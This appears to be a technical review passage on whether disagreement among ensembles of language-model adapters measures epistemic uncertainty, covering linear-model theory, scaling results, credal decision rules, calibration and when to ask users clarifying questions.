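Suppose each member of an ensemble is a linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every member is trained on the same single example, with input (1, 0) and outcome 1. Training moves w₁ to 1 but doesn't change w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the prediction for that input. At the new input (1, 1), each member predicts 1 plus its starting value of w₂. If the starting values have standard deviation σ₀, the variance among the members' predictions is σ₀². A developer who uses starting values ten times as large will measure a hundred times as much variance from the same data.

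The theorem extends this to any linear model with more weights than training examples, where the data contain no noise and training follows the gradient of the squared error until it fits them exactly. Starting from normal random weights of standard deviation σ₀, the variance among members at a new input x is

σ₀² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that no combination of the training inputs can produce. A Bayesian whose prior gives each weight a standard deviation of τ would have a predictive variance of τ² ‖Px‖². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (σ₀/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

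Young concludes that disagreement tracks the optimisation, not the epistemic uncertainty. This seems too strong for the linear case, where the two variances differ only by a constant factor. Both are zero wherever the training inputs determine the answer, and they rank all new inputs in the same order. An operator could therefore use the ensemble to find which requests the data leave most open, provided the prior favours no direction over another, as in the theorem. The ensemble's absolute variance, though, has no meaning until someone calibrates it.

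The formula needs changing for standard LoRA, because B starts at zero and no random change to the base model is left over. The random matrix A still matters, though. Consider one layer with a single output, and one training input z₁ for which the adapter must learn to change the output by y. If A hardly moves during training, the change at another input z is

y × (Az₁ · Az) / ‖Az₁‖²

The overall scale of A cancels out. Suppose z is perpendicular to z₁ and has the same length, so the training example gives no information about how the output should change at z. The members' changes at z then average zero, with a variance of roughly y²/(r − 2), where r is the adapter's rank. The standard deviation is 0.41 times the learned change at rank 8 and 0.71 times at rank 4. In this small model, the developer's choice of rank sets the amount of disagreement.

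A real adapter has many layers, and the order of the data adds disagreement that neither theorem describes. So the figures for rank 4 and rank 8 shouldn't be read as forecasts. The joint training in *Soft Specialists* starts closer to Young's original formula, because B is random there too.

### The part of the error that an ensemble can see

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure how much of a model's error shows up as disagreement. They start from the reducible loss, which is the log loss above the minimum E that a perfect predictor would have. For calibrated models, they count all of it as epistemic, because it is the information in the context that the model fails to use. It then divides exactly:

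average member loss − E = (average member loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E)

The first bracket, which they call visible, is the excess loss that pooling recovers. The second, which they call invisible, is the excess that remains after pooling. With equal numbers of coin models A and B, the average loss of 1.020 nats exceeds the minimum of 0.673 by 0.347, of which 0.342 is visible and 0.005 invisible. With ten copies of model A, the whole excess of 0.311 is invisible.

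They mostly pool by averaging log probabilities and rescaling, because the visible part then depends only on the members' predictions and not on which outcome occurred. Their public-model ensembles were usually pairs of similar size, either trained from different seeds or taken from successive releases, and they scored them on web text from August 2026. Both parts shrank as the models grew, roughly as powers of the number of parameters. The table converts their fitted exponents into the reduction from making a model ten times larger:

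| Model family | Visible exponent | Invisible exponent | Fall in visible part | Fall in invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| DataDecide, C4 data | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Their own small models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

Larger models disagree less, but the errors they share shrink faster, so a growing fraction of the remaining error is visible as disagreement. The size of that fraction depends on E, which nobody knows exactly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use 0.317 nats per byte of text and consider anything from 0.260 to 0.334 plausible. The visible part doesn't depend on E, so its exponents are more certain.

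More training data made little difference to the visible part beyond about 25 bytes per parameter. Young's first theorem would predict a collapse, so networks of this kind seem to be far from the regime it describes at these training budgets. Disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chess games and formal proofs. At larger model sizes, it also predicted better than entropy where a model would be far from a stronger reference model. This is some of the best evidence that disagreement between separately trained networks is informative.

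Adapters keep much less of it, because they share so much training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took partly trained copies of their small models and continued training each copy with the data in a different order. If the copies separate after a fraction b/T of the training, the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent runs, is approximately

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Two networks that separate halfway through training lose 63% of the disagreement found between independent networks, and two that separate with a tenth of the training left lose about 82%. Training only LoRA adapters after separating at five eighths of the way reduced the remaining disagreement by a factor of two to four. Together, these results imply that a pair of adapters would show only about 8% to 15% as much disagreement as a pair of independent networks. Even with the rank raised to half the width of the network,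 adapters showed less than half the disagreement of full training from the same point.

These adapters continued the original pre-training, but fine-tuning on new material can create disagreements about that material that the formula doesn't cover. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention work on classification that found good diversity in LoRA ensembles, although it compared them with other models fine-tuned from the same base. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' result still suggests that adapters will reveal little of the uncertainty left over from pre-training. The same limitation should apply to the Laplace and variational methods, which vary the predictions around a single solution.

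Forcing members to disagree doesn't necessarily help. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues directly rewarded disagreement, the visible part grew at every model size, but mostly because the individual members got worse, which largely cancelled the gain in pooled loss. The joint training in *Soft Specialists* uses no such reward, although responsibility starvation can have a similar effect.

Most of the ensembles also predicted less well than a single larger model that used the same resources. The gap generally narrowed with size, and the fitted laws imply that ensembles will eventually predict better if the trends continue.

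### Errors that every member shares

Wang and colleagues' results contain an example of shared error. On the STEM questions, which have four options, their five-adapter ensemble was right 41% of the time but had a log loss of 4.04 nats. Guessing uniformly would have given 1.39. A correct top choice has a probability of at least a quarter, so its loss is at most 1.39 nats, and the loss on the missed questions must have averaged at least 5.9. That corresponds to a pooled probability of about 0.3% for the right answer. Each adapter contributes a fifth of the pool, so on a question with that loss, all five were confidently wrong, each giving the right answer at most about 1.4%.

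Reward models, which score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning, are a harder test for ensembles, because training the language model against an ensemble tends to exploit any errors its members share. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among reward models was only weakly correlated with their errors. They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them came from one pre-trained model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it, since some errors appeared in every member. Ensembles whose members had different pre-training seeds generalised better than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, which is consistent with the later result on shared training.

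Networks of another kind can agree closely even without any shared training. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five networks that make predictions about graphs, such as road maps and molecules. In image recognition, an ensemble typically gives test outcomes about 20% more probability than a single network does. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression. Most of the regression gain came from a slightly more accurate average prediction rather than from better estimates of uncertainty.

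The networks computed nearly the same function, even though their weights differed enough that averaging them generally gave a worse network than a typical member. On a traffic-speed prediction task, the networks' agreement was badly misleading. The ensemble's log loss was 2.39, compared with 1.37 for a constant prediction that ignored the road map. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured roads, scored 0.98.

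Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to the way these networks pass information between neighbouring points, which makes neighbouring predictions similar. Consider how far one member's prediction departs from the ensemble's average. The departure is close to zero at the training points, which every member fits, and it can change only gradually from one neighbour to the next. So it can't become large unless some points are poorly connected to the training data. They turn this into an upper bound on the total variance among members:

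total variance ≤ (R − R_min) / λ

This version of the bound applies to members that fit the training points exactly. R limits how much predictions can vary between neighbours on average, R_min is the least they can vary while fitting the training points, and λ is small when some points are poorly connected to the training points. The bound doesn't include how far the predictions are from the truth at the other points.

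Language models don't pass information in this way, so the bound doesn't directly apply to adapters. But adapters have their own constraints, including the frozen base model, the low rank and any penalty for moving away from the starting point. If the base model has learned a wrong date and the fine-tuning data never mention it, all ten adapters will probably repeat it. Their disagreement is more likely to expose what they learned unreliably from fine-tuning.

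### Disagreement between different models

The evidence is more encouraging when the members have less in common. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. They studied confident mistakes, which checking a model against itself can't catch because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

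Their method needs only the text of the answers and a score for how similar two answers are in meaning. For a given model, they compute

self-inconsistency = 1 − average similarity among its own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

Cross-model disagreement is the average dissimilarity between a model's answers and other models' answers, minus the model's self-inconsistency. For example, a model that always gives the same answer has a self-inconsistency of 0. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to that answer, their average dissimilarity is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the cross-model disagreement is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

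Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones. The difference faded as self-inconsistency rose. Hamidieh and colleagues then tested the total as a warning of error on ten tasks, using two answers from each of the five models in place of ten from one. They measured how often a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. On every task, the total beat self-inconsistency on average, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several documents. On short factual questions, the total scored 0.70 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.59 for self-inconsistency, and 0.58 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 0.53.

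Cross-model disagreement worked much less well by itself and was useful mainly as an addition to self-inconsistency. Hamidieh and colleagues also measured the error rate that remains when a system declines to answer its most uncertain questions. Averaged over all thresholds for declining, this error rate was higher with cross-model disagreement than with self-inconsistency on seven of the ten tasks, and it was lowest with the total of the two on all ten.

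Disagreement was most informative on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, because correct answers to a factual question are alike, whereas models that don't know the answer tend to make different mistakes. It is less informative when many different answers are acceptable, as in summarising a news article, because good answers also differ. It should also be less informative when models share a mistake. The gain was limited on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but a misconception that all five models had learned would have the same effect.

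Both conditions are unfavourable for ten adapters answering a borderline request. The request may have no single right response, so the adapters can disagree without any of them being wrong. They also share a base model, so they may agree because they all make the same mistake. Hamidieh and colleagues warn against ensembles of nearly identical models, such as slightly perturbed copies of one model, because these can show little disagreement even when all of them are wrong. Training adapters on several base models would come closer to the ensemble they tested, but the operator would have to store and run all of those base models.

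## When should a deployed system report the spread, and when should it pool?

A system that has to respond immediately, and that loses only when its response is wrong, needs nothing more than the pooled distribution. Let u(a, y) be the payoff of action a when the outcome is y, and let wₖ be the weight on member k. The expected payoff of the action is

Σₖ wₖ Σᵧ pₖ(y) u(a, y) = Σᵧ p̄(y) u(a, y)

The best action depends on the members' predictions only through their average, p̄, so two ensembles with the same average have the same best action. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* uses this kind of calculation to define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. For squared error this is the variance of the prediction, and for log loss it is the entropy.

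A system that can decline to respond still needs only the pooled probability, not the spread, if declining has a fixed payoff. Suppose a right response earns 1 point, a wrong one loses κ points and declining earns nothing. The system should then respond whenever the pooled probability of its best response is at least κ/(1 + κ). The same is true if the system can defer to a person who is right 80% of the time, whichever member is right.

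The spread matters when the value of some action depends on which member is right. Such actions include asking the user a question, deferring to a reviewer who knows which policy applies, and abstaining until more information arrives.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the members estimate the probability that the system should answer a request rather than refuse it, and two requests both have a pooled probability of 0.5. For the unanimous request, every member gives 0.5. For the split request, half give 0.95 and half give 0.05. Before responding, the system can ask a question that reveals which half is right, such as whether the user is a locksmith. Answering takes the user time, and the operator would give up as much as 0.1 in accuracy to save the user that time.

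If the system doesn't ask, it is right half the time on either request. If it asks, it is right 95% of the time on the split request, so its accuracy minus the 0.1 penalty for asking rises from 0.5 to 0.85. On the unanimous request, the reply doesn't change any prediction, so the same measure falls to 0.4. An operator who had only the pooled probabilities would have to treat the two requests alike.

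In general, learning which member is right raises expected accuracy by

Σₖ wₖ max(pₖ, 1 − pₖ) − max(p̄, 1 − p̄)

The table applies this to four ensembles, each with half of its members at each value:

| Members | Pooled | Mutual information | Accuracy without asking | Accuracy after asking | Net of the 0.1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
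| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.119 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Members at 0.95 and 0.55 have about six times the mutual information of members at 0.6 and 0.4, but asking the question has no value for the first pair because the system would answer the request either way. A threshold on mutual information would therefore sometimes trigger the wrong questions.

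This calculation doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so asking can be worthwhile even when more training data would not shrink the spread, as with the locksmiths' association.

Young also derives which observation does most to reduce epistemic uncertainty. It is the one that maximises

I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

where J is the hidden fact, Z the reply, Y the outcome and D the data. The subtracted term is information about J that doesn't help to predict Y. For members at 0.95 and 0.55, a reply that identifies the right member carries 0.693 nats about J, of which only 0.119 help to predict the outcome. With accuracy as the payoff, even those 0.119 nats are useless.

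The example assumes that the members represent possibilities that the question can distinguish. If they split because of random starting values, the reply wouldn't show which half was right, and asking would waste the user's time. Asking can also be useful when the members agree. When an association follows its hidden rule 90% of the time, well-trained adapters can all predict 0.5. The formula then gives asking a value of zero, although learning the rule would raise accuracy to 0.9, or 0.8 after subtracting the penalty for asking.

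Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the same reasoning into a procedure for language-model agents. The agent has a belief b about what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected payoff of its best action under that belief. A question q with possible replies r has the net value

Σᵣ P(r | q, b) V(bᵣ) − V(b) − c

where bᵣ is the belief after reply r and c is the cost of asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its belief, and repeats until no question is worth its cost. The language model itself estimates the beliefs and simulates the replies, which Dong and colleagues keep manageable by allowing only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

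The procedure was tested on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three tasks: guessing an animal or a medical diagnosis, predicting a user's choice of flight, and shopping from incomplete instructions. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the guessing task, where a correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal, it scored 14.14 with a penalty of 0.01 per question. Asking whenever confidence fell below the best threshold scored 11.49. The beliefs came from probabilities that a single model stated when prompted, so these results support the rule for asking but don't show that adapter spread would be a good source of beliefs.

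### Decisions about several requests

Pooling can also lose information when one decision covers several outcomes. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two forecasters of a coin. The first believes that each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. The second believes there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

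The same thing can happen with a customer who sends many requests like the split one, all under the same unknown policy. If the operator learns whether the first response was right, the weights on the two halves become 0.95 and 0.05, and the expected accuracy on the next request is 0.905. With unanimous members, it stays at 0.5. An operator who kept only the pooled predictions couldn't make this update. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses joint predictions of several outcomes to separate real ambiguity from a shortage of data. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), clear differences between methods appeared when the benchmark scored ten predictions jointly.

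### Keeping a set of distributions

The value of asking depends on the weights wₖ. A system can instead keep the members as a set of distributions without assigning them weights. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* does this with five adapters. Its *credal set* contains every possible weighted average of their predictions. The lower probability of a candidate answer is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.

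The system decides by a rule called interval dominance:

1. Compute the lower and upper probability of each candidate.
2. Find the largest lower probability.
3. Rule out every candidate whose upper probability is smaller than that.
4. If one candidate is left, commit to it. Otherwise, present all the candidates that are left.

With two candidates, the system commits exactly when every member prefers the same one, so learning which member is right wouldn't change the response. It presents "answer" and "refuse" together for both the unanimous and the split request, but only the split request calls for a question. The operator can see this only from the interval widths, which are 0 for the unanimous request and 0.9 for the split one.

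The rule is more cautious when there are more candidates. For example, one adapter might give candidates a, b and c probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while another gives them 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Both adapters give a the highest probability, but the upper probability of b (0.45) exceeds the lower probability of a (0.40), so the system presents both a and b.

Open-ended answers need an extra step because adapters can word the same answer differently. One test question asked what families make for a Diwali celebration. The probability of beginning the answer with "special" ranged from 0.029 to 0.938 across adapters, mostly because some capitalised the word. The system therefore searches for likely complete answers and groups those that the adapters judge to have the same meaning. All five answers it found for this question had the same meaning. The lower probability of that meaning was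 0.776, and the system correctly committed to it.

The search can't list every possible answer, so the method adds each adapter's unexplored probability to its upper bounds. It also commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is at least as large as the largest unexplored probability.

The experiments covered three base models and five data sets, with the same five adapters pooled for comparison. The table shows each method's accuracy on the 80% of questions it ranked as most certain, with the credal figure first and the pooled figure second. The pooled figure uses the better of two rankings, by entropy or by mutual information.

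| Data set | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 85.0 / 84.5 | 84.5 / 84.0 | 82.5 / 79.0 |
| TriviaQA, with a passage | 91.5 / 92.0 | 92.0 / 94.0 | 86.0 / 90.5 |
| TriviaQA, without a passage | 84.5 / 83.5 | 86.5 / 85.0 | 62.0 / 66.0 |
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | 99.8 / 99.5 | 98.0 / 96.8 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 95.3 / 95.0 | 89.0 / 85.3 | 93.8 / 94.0 |

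The credal ranking was better in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but many of the differences were tiny. On CoQA and TriviaQA, a difference of half a percentage point is one question out of 200. Most of the useful information seems to come from having the five adapters, however the operator combines them.

Replacing the CoQA passages with wrong ones cut the share of questions the credal system answered from 31–48% to 4–8%, without any threshold tuning. The pooled ensemble's entropy threshold was set so that it answered as many questions as the credal system when the passages were intact. With the wrong passages, it answered at most 8%, though on Gemma its share was more than twice the credal system's.

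This fall reflects unexplored probability rather than disagreement among the adapters. With the wrong passages, the average unexplored probability rose from 0.36–0.51 to 0.73–0.88. Once more than half of an adapter's probability is unexplored, no answer's lower probability can be as large as the unexplored share, so the system can't commit, even with five identical adapters. When the system did commit on a corrupted passage, it was right only 22–33% of the time.

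Interval dominance has no explicit threshold, but in practice it acts much like a rule that answers only when even the least favourable adapter gives the answer a probability of at least one half. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −κ and declining 0, a system that maximises its worst-case expected score answers when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). At κ = 1, where this threshold is one half, the system agreed with interval dominance on at least 98.4% of the open-ended questions in every setting. An operator who knows how bad a wrong answer is relative to a right one can do better by setting κ to match. On CoQA with Llama, κ = 0.5 led to answers on 54% of questions with 93% accuracy, and κ = 4 to answers on 16% with 100% accuracy.

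The fifth data set, AdvBench, contains harmful requests. The Gemma system committed on 97% of them, compared with 38% of harmless instructions, because all of its adapters refused. The level of agreement among adapters therefore does not indicate whether a request is safe.

### Should the members have weights?

A Bayesian would object to leaving out the weights. Alamri and colleagues note that Leonard Savage tied minimising subjective risk to seven postulates of rational choice, which rule out, for example, contradictory rankings of actions. Someone who satisfies these postulates acts as if they had a single probability distribution. A set of distributions can leave two actions unranked, and a worst-case rule for choosing between them can pick the action that only one distribution favours.

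Suppose nine adapters give an answer a probability of 0.9 and a tenth gives it 0.3. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.84. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering has an expected score of 0.68. Under the tenth adapter alone, the expected score would be −0.4, so a system using the worst-case rule declines to answer and scores 0. Adding more adapters can't fix this, because more adapters can only widen the intervals for a given list of candidates.

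The reply in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* comes from robust Bayesian statistics, which "declines to choose weights the evidence does not supply". Equal weights only reflect how many adapters the developer trained in each way. Adding five more copies of the adapter at 0.3 would lower the pooled probability from 0.84 to 0.66 without any new evidence.

This is a good argument against treating equal weights as a posterior. But the ends of the interval are just as arbitrary, since dropping the one adapter at 0.3 would raise the lower probability to 0.9. The case for reporting a set of probabilities is strongest when the operator has no labelled requests like those the system will face. If the operator does have them, stacking can estimate the weights, and a rule that ignores the labels discards information.

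Often the decision doesn't depend on who is right about this. For the split request, let w be the weight on the members at 0.95. Asking the question raises accuracy by 0.9 times the smaller of w and 1 − w, so if asking carries a penalty of 0.1, it is worthwhile whenever w is between 1/9 and 8/9. An operator can work out the best action over a plausible range of weights, and needs exact weights only if the best action changes within that range.

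### Calibrating the two uncertainties separately

Even when the spread is informative, it may be the wrong size. Developers commonly pool the members first and then apply temperature scaling to the result. *JUCAL* adjusts the members before pooling them, using two constants. Write fₘ for the logits of member m, the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities, and f̄ for their average across members. The calibrated prediction is

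(1/M) Σₘ softmax( [f̄ + c₂ (fₘ − f̄)] / c₁ )

Raising c₁ makes each member less confident, and raising c₂ moves the members further apart. The method uses the values of c₁ and c₂ that give the lowest log loss on held-out examples.

If two members both have log odds of 2 on a yes-or-no question, the pooled probability is 0.88, whatever c₂ is. If their log odds are 0 and 4, the average is still 2, but the pooled probability is 0.74 when c₂ is 1. Setting c₂ to 2 moves the log odds to −2 and 6, which lowers the pooled probability to 0.56. Raising c₂ therefore makes the system less confident only where its members disagree, whereas a single temperature applied to the pooled predictions would change the probabilities on both questions.

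In tests on six text-classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it, the method reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. The system also needed to list up to 20% fewer labels on average to include the right one at a chosen high rate, usually 99%. On most of the data sets, five members calibrated this way beat fifty calibrated with a single temperature, with about a tenth of the computation at prediction time. If a person has to step in whenever the list has more than one label, reducing its average length from 1.2 to 1.1 can halve the number of interventions.

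These ensembles drew on models fine-tuned from several base models with 17 to 770 million parameters, so their members probably varied more than adapters on one base model. Nobody has yet extended the method to chatbots. Evenly split requests also give the method no information about c₂, even though c₂ determines how much a question is worth on them. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, the members of the split request would move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.81 and 0.19. The pooled probability would stay at 0.5, so the log loss would not change, but the net accuracy after asking would fall from 0.85 to 0.71.

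### Checks before trusting the spread

An operator should pool if the best action is the same under every member. Otherwise, the spread is worth reporting to whoever can act on it, such as a reviewer or the part of the system that decides whether to ask a question. The recipient needs to know what each group of members would do, because a variance of 0.20 doesn't show which question to ask. This assumes that the spread reflects something about the request, an assumption the operator can test.

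An operator can compare the original ensemble with a seeds-only ensemble, in which the same number of adapters are trained independently on the same data with the same settings and only the random seed changes. If the seeds-only adapters disagree as much on the same requests, the original spread may be only initialisation noise. If the original ensemble disagrees more, its training method has added disagreement, though not necessarily in response to conflict in the data. Retraining both ensembles with new seeds shows whether the adapters disagree on the same requests each time. The operator should pool where the disagreement doesn't recur. The credal experiments varied several training settings along with the seed and had no seeds-only ensemble, so they can't separate these causes.

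To test whether spread predicts held-out error, developers can compare requests with similar pooled probabilities but different amounts of spread. If the system makes more errors where the spread is high, the pooled prediction is overconfident there, and the spread should affect when the system declines or defers. If the error rates match, the pooled probability is enough for those decisions. Asking a question may still help in that case, because the unanimous and split requests both have a 50% error rate before the question.

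In the credal experiments with Gemma, the pooled ensemble's entropy was better than its mutual information at picking out wrong answers in all five settings. On CoQA, a random wrong answer had higher entropy than a random right one 81% of the time, compared with 72% for mutual information. But mutual information was better at detecting corrupted inputs in four of the five settings. An operator should compare the two measures on the kind of failure the spread is meant to catch.

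If the spread shrinks as labels for similar requests accumulate, the members had too little data, and collecting more labels may take less effort in the long run than questioning users. In the *JUCAL* ensembles, which had up to fifty members, estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six tasks when the training data grew from a tenth of the full set to all of it, while estimated aleatoric uncertainty had no consistent trend. The fall can be hard to see with PrO training, because in theory doubling the data narrows the spread by only about 16%.

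If the spread doesn't shrink, the cause may be conflict, missing context, a narrow model class or training noise. Young proves that when ordinary data can't identify a hidden fact, adding more of that data never reduces epistemic uncertainty and generally increases it. A spread that grows with more data is therefore no reason to rule out a hidden fact that a question could reveal.

The operator can enlarge the adapter by raising its rank, or train all of the weights if there is enough compute. If the spread disappears and the predictions are at least as good, the small adapters were each doing part of a task that one larger adapter can do. The operator can then use the larger adapter, or pool, unless the context check shows that asking a question would help. If the spread remains, low rank is probably not the cause. Each rank needs its own seeds-only comparison because initialisation noise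 can depend on the rank.

To test whether missing context explains the disagreement, the operator can add a plausible missing fact to the inputs, such as the user's occupation or the applicable policy, and retrain if the original data lacked it. If the members then agree on one response for locksmiths and another for everyone else, the system should ask for the user's occupation when it is missing. If they still disagree, the split has some other cause. This check is also worth running on requests where the members already agree, since they may all be averaging over the same unknown fact.

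Added context can increase the spread at first, because each combination of inputs has fewer training examples. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes more generally that extra input variables tend to reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty. If the spread rises after context is added, the operator should therefore collect more examples with that context before giving up on it.

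### Comparing the Bayes and PrO fits

Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, propose a more formal check. An analyst fits both an ordinary posterior and a PrO posterior to the same data. If the model class contains the truth, their predictions should converge. If a mixture predicts better than any single model, the predictions should stay apart. The test statistic is

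T = (1/n) Σᵢ MMD²( P_PrO(· | xᵢ), P_Bayes(· | xᵢ) )

where MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a measure of distance between distributions. For a choice between two outcomes, one version of MMD² is the sum of the squared differences in probability. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the PrO prediction approaches 0.6 and the Bayesian one 0.9, so T approaches 0.18.

Liu and colleagues use a parametric bootstrap to find out how large T could be by chance. They set the parameters to the ordinary posterior mean, generate artificial outcomes from that model, refit both posteriors and recompute T. Repeating this many times shows what values of T to expect when the model class is right. If T computed from the real data is far above those values, that is evidence of misspecification.

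In simulated regressions, the test detected wrong models, more easily with more data and less easily with more parameters. The larger case study was a simulated seismic survey with 441 unknown wave speeds and 256 travel times between 16 sensors. The bootstrap needed too much computation there, so Liu and colleagues compared the two posteriors by eye. The posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the right sensor positions and clearly different when it had the wrong ones. The proof that the test has the right false-alarm rate covers only regressions that are linear in their parameters, and it relies on a condition that Liu and colleagues haven't yet verified.

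A large T would mean that a mixture captures something single adapters miss, which is a reason to keep the members separate and look for the cause of the split. A small T is harder to interpret. T would approach zero for the coin that lands heads 95% of the time, even though both models are wrong. T could also be small because the test had too little data for so many parameters.

Nobody has yet reported running this test on adapters. One could approximate the two fits by training ensembles with α near 0 and α = 1, then compare their probabilities of refusing each request. Responsibility starvation could make the ensembles differ even without misspecification, but it would probably affect the artificial data sets too, so the bootstrap should allow for at least part of it. With ten adapters in each ensemble, the real data and 19 artificial data sets would require 400 adapters. That would take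 around 400 GPU-hours, based on the training time of about one GPU-hour per adapter reported for the credal experiments. A value of T larger on the real data than on all 19 artificial sets would be significant at roughly the 5% level.
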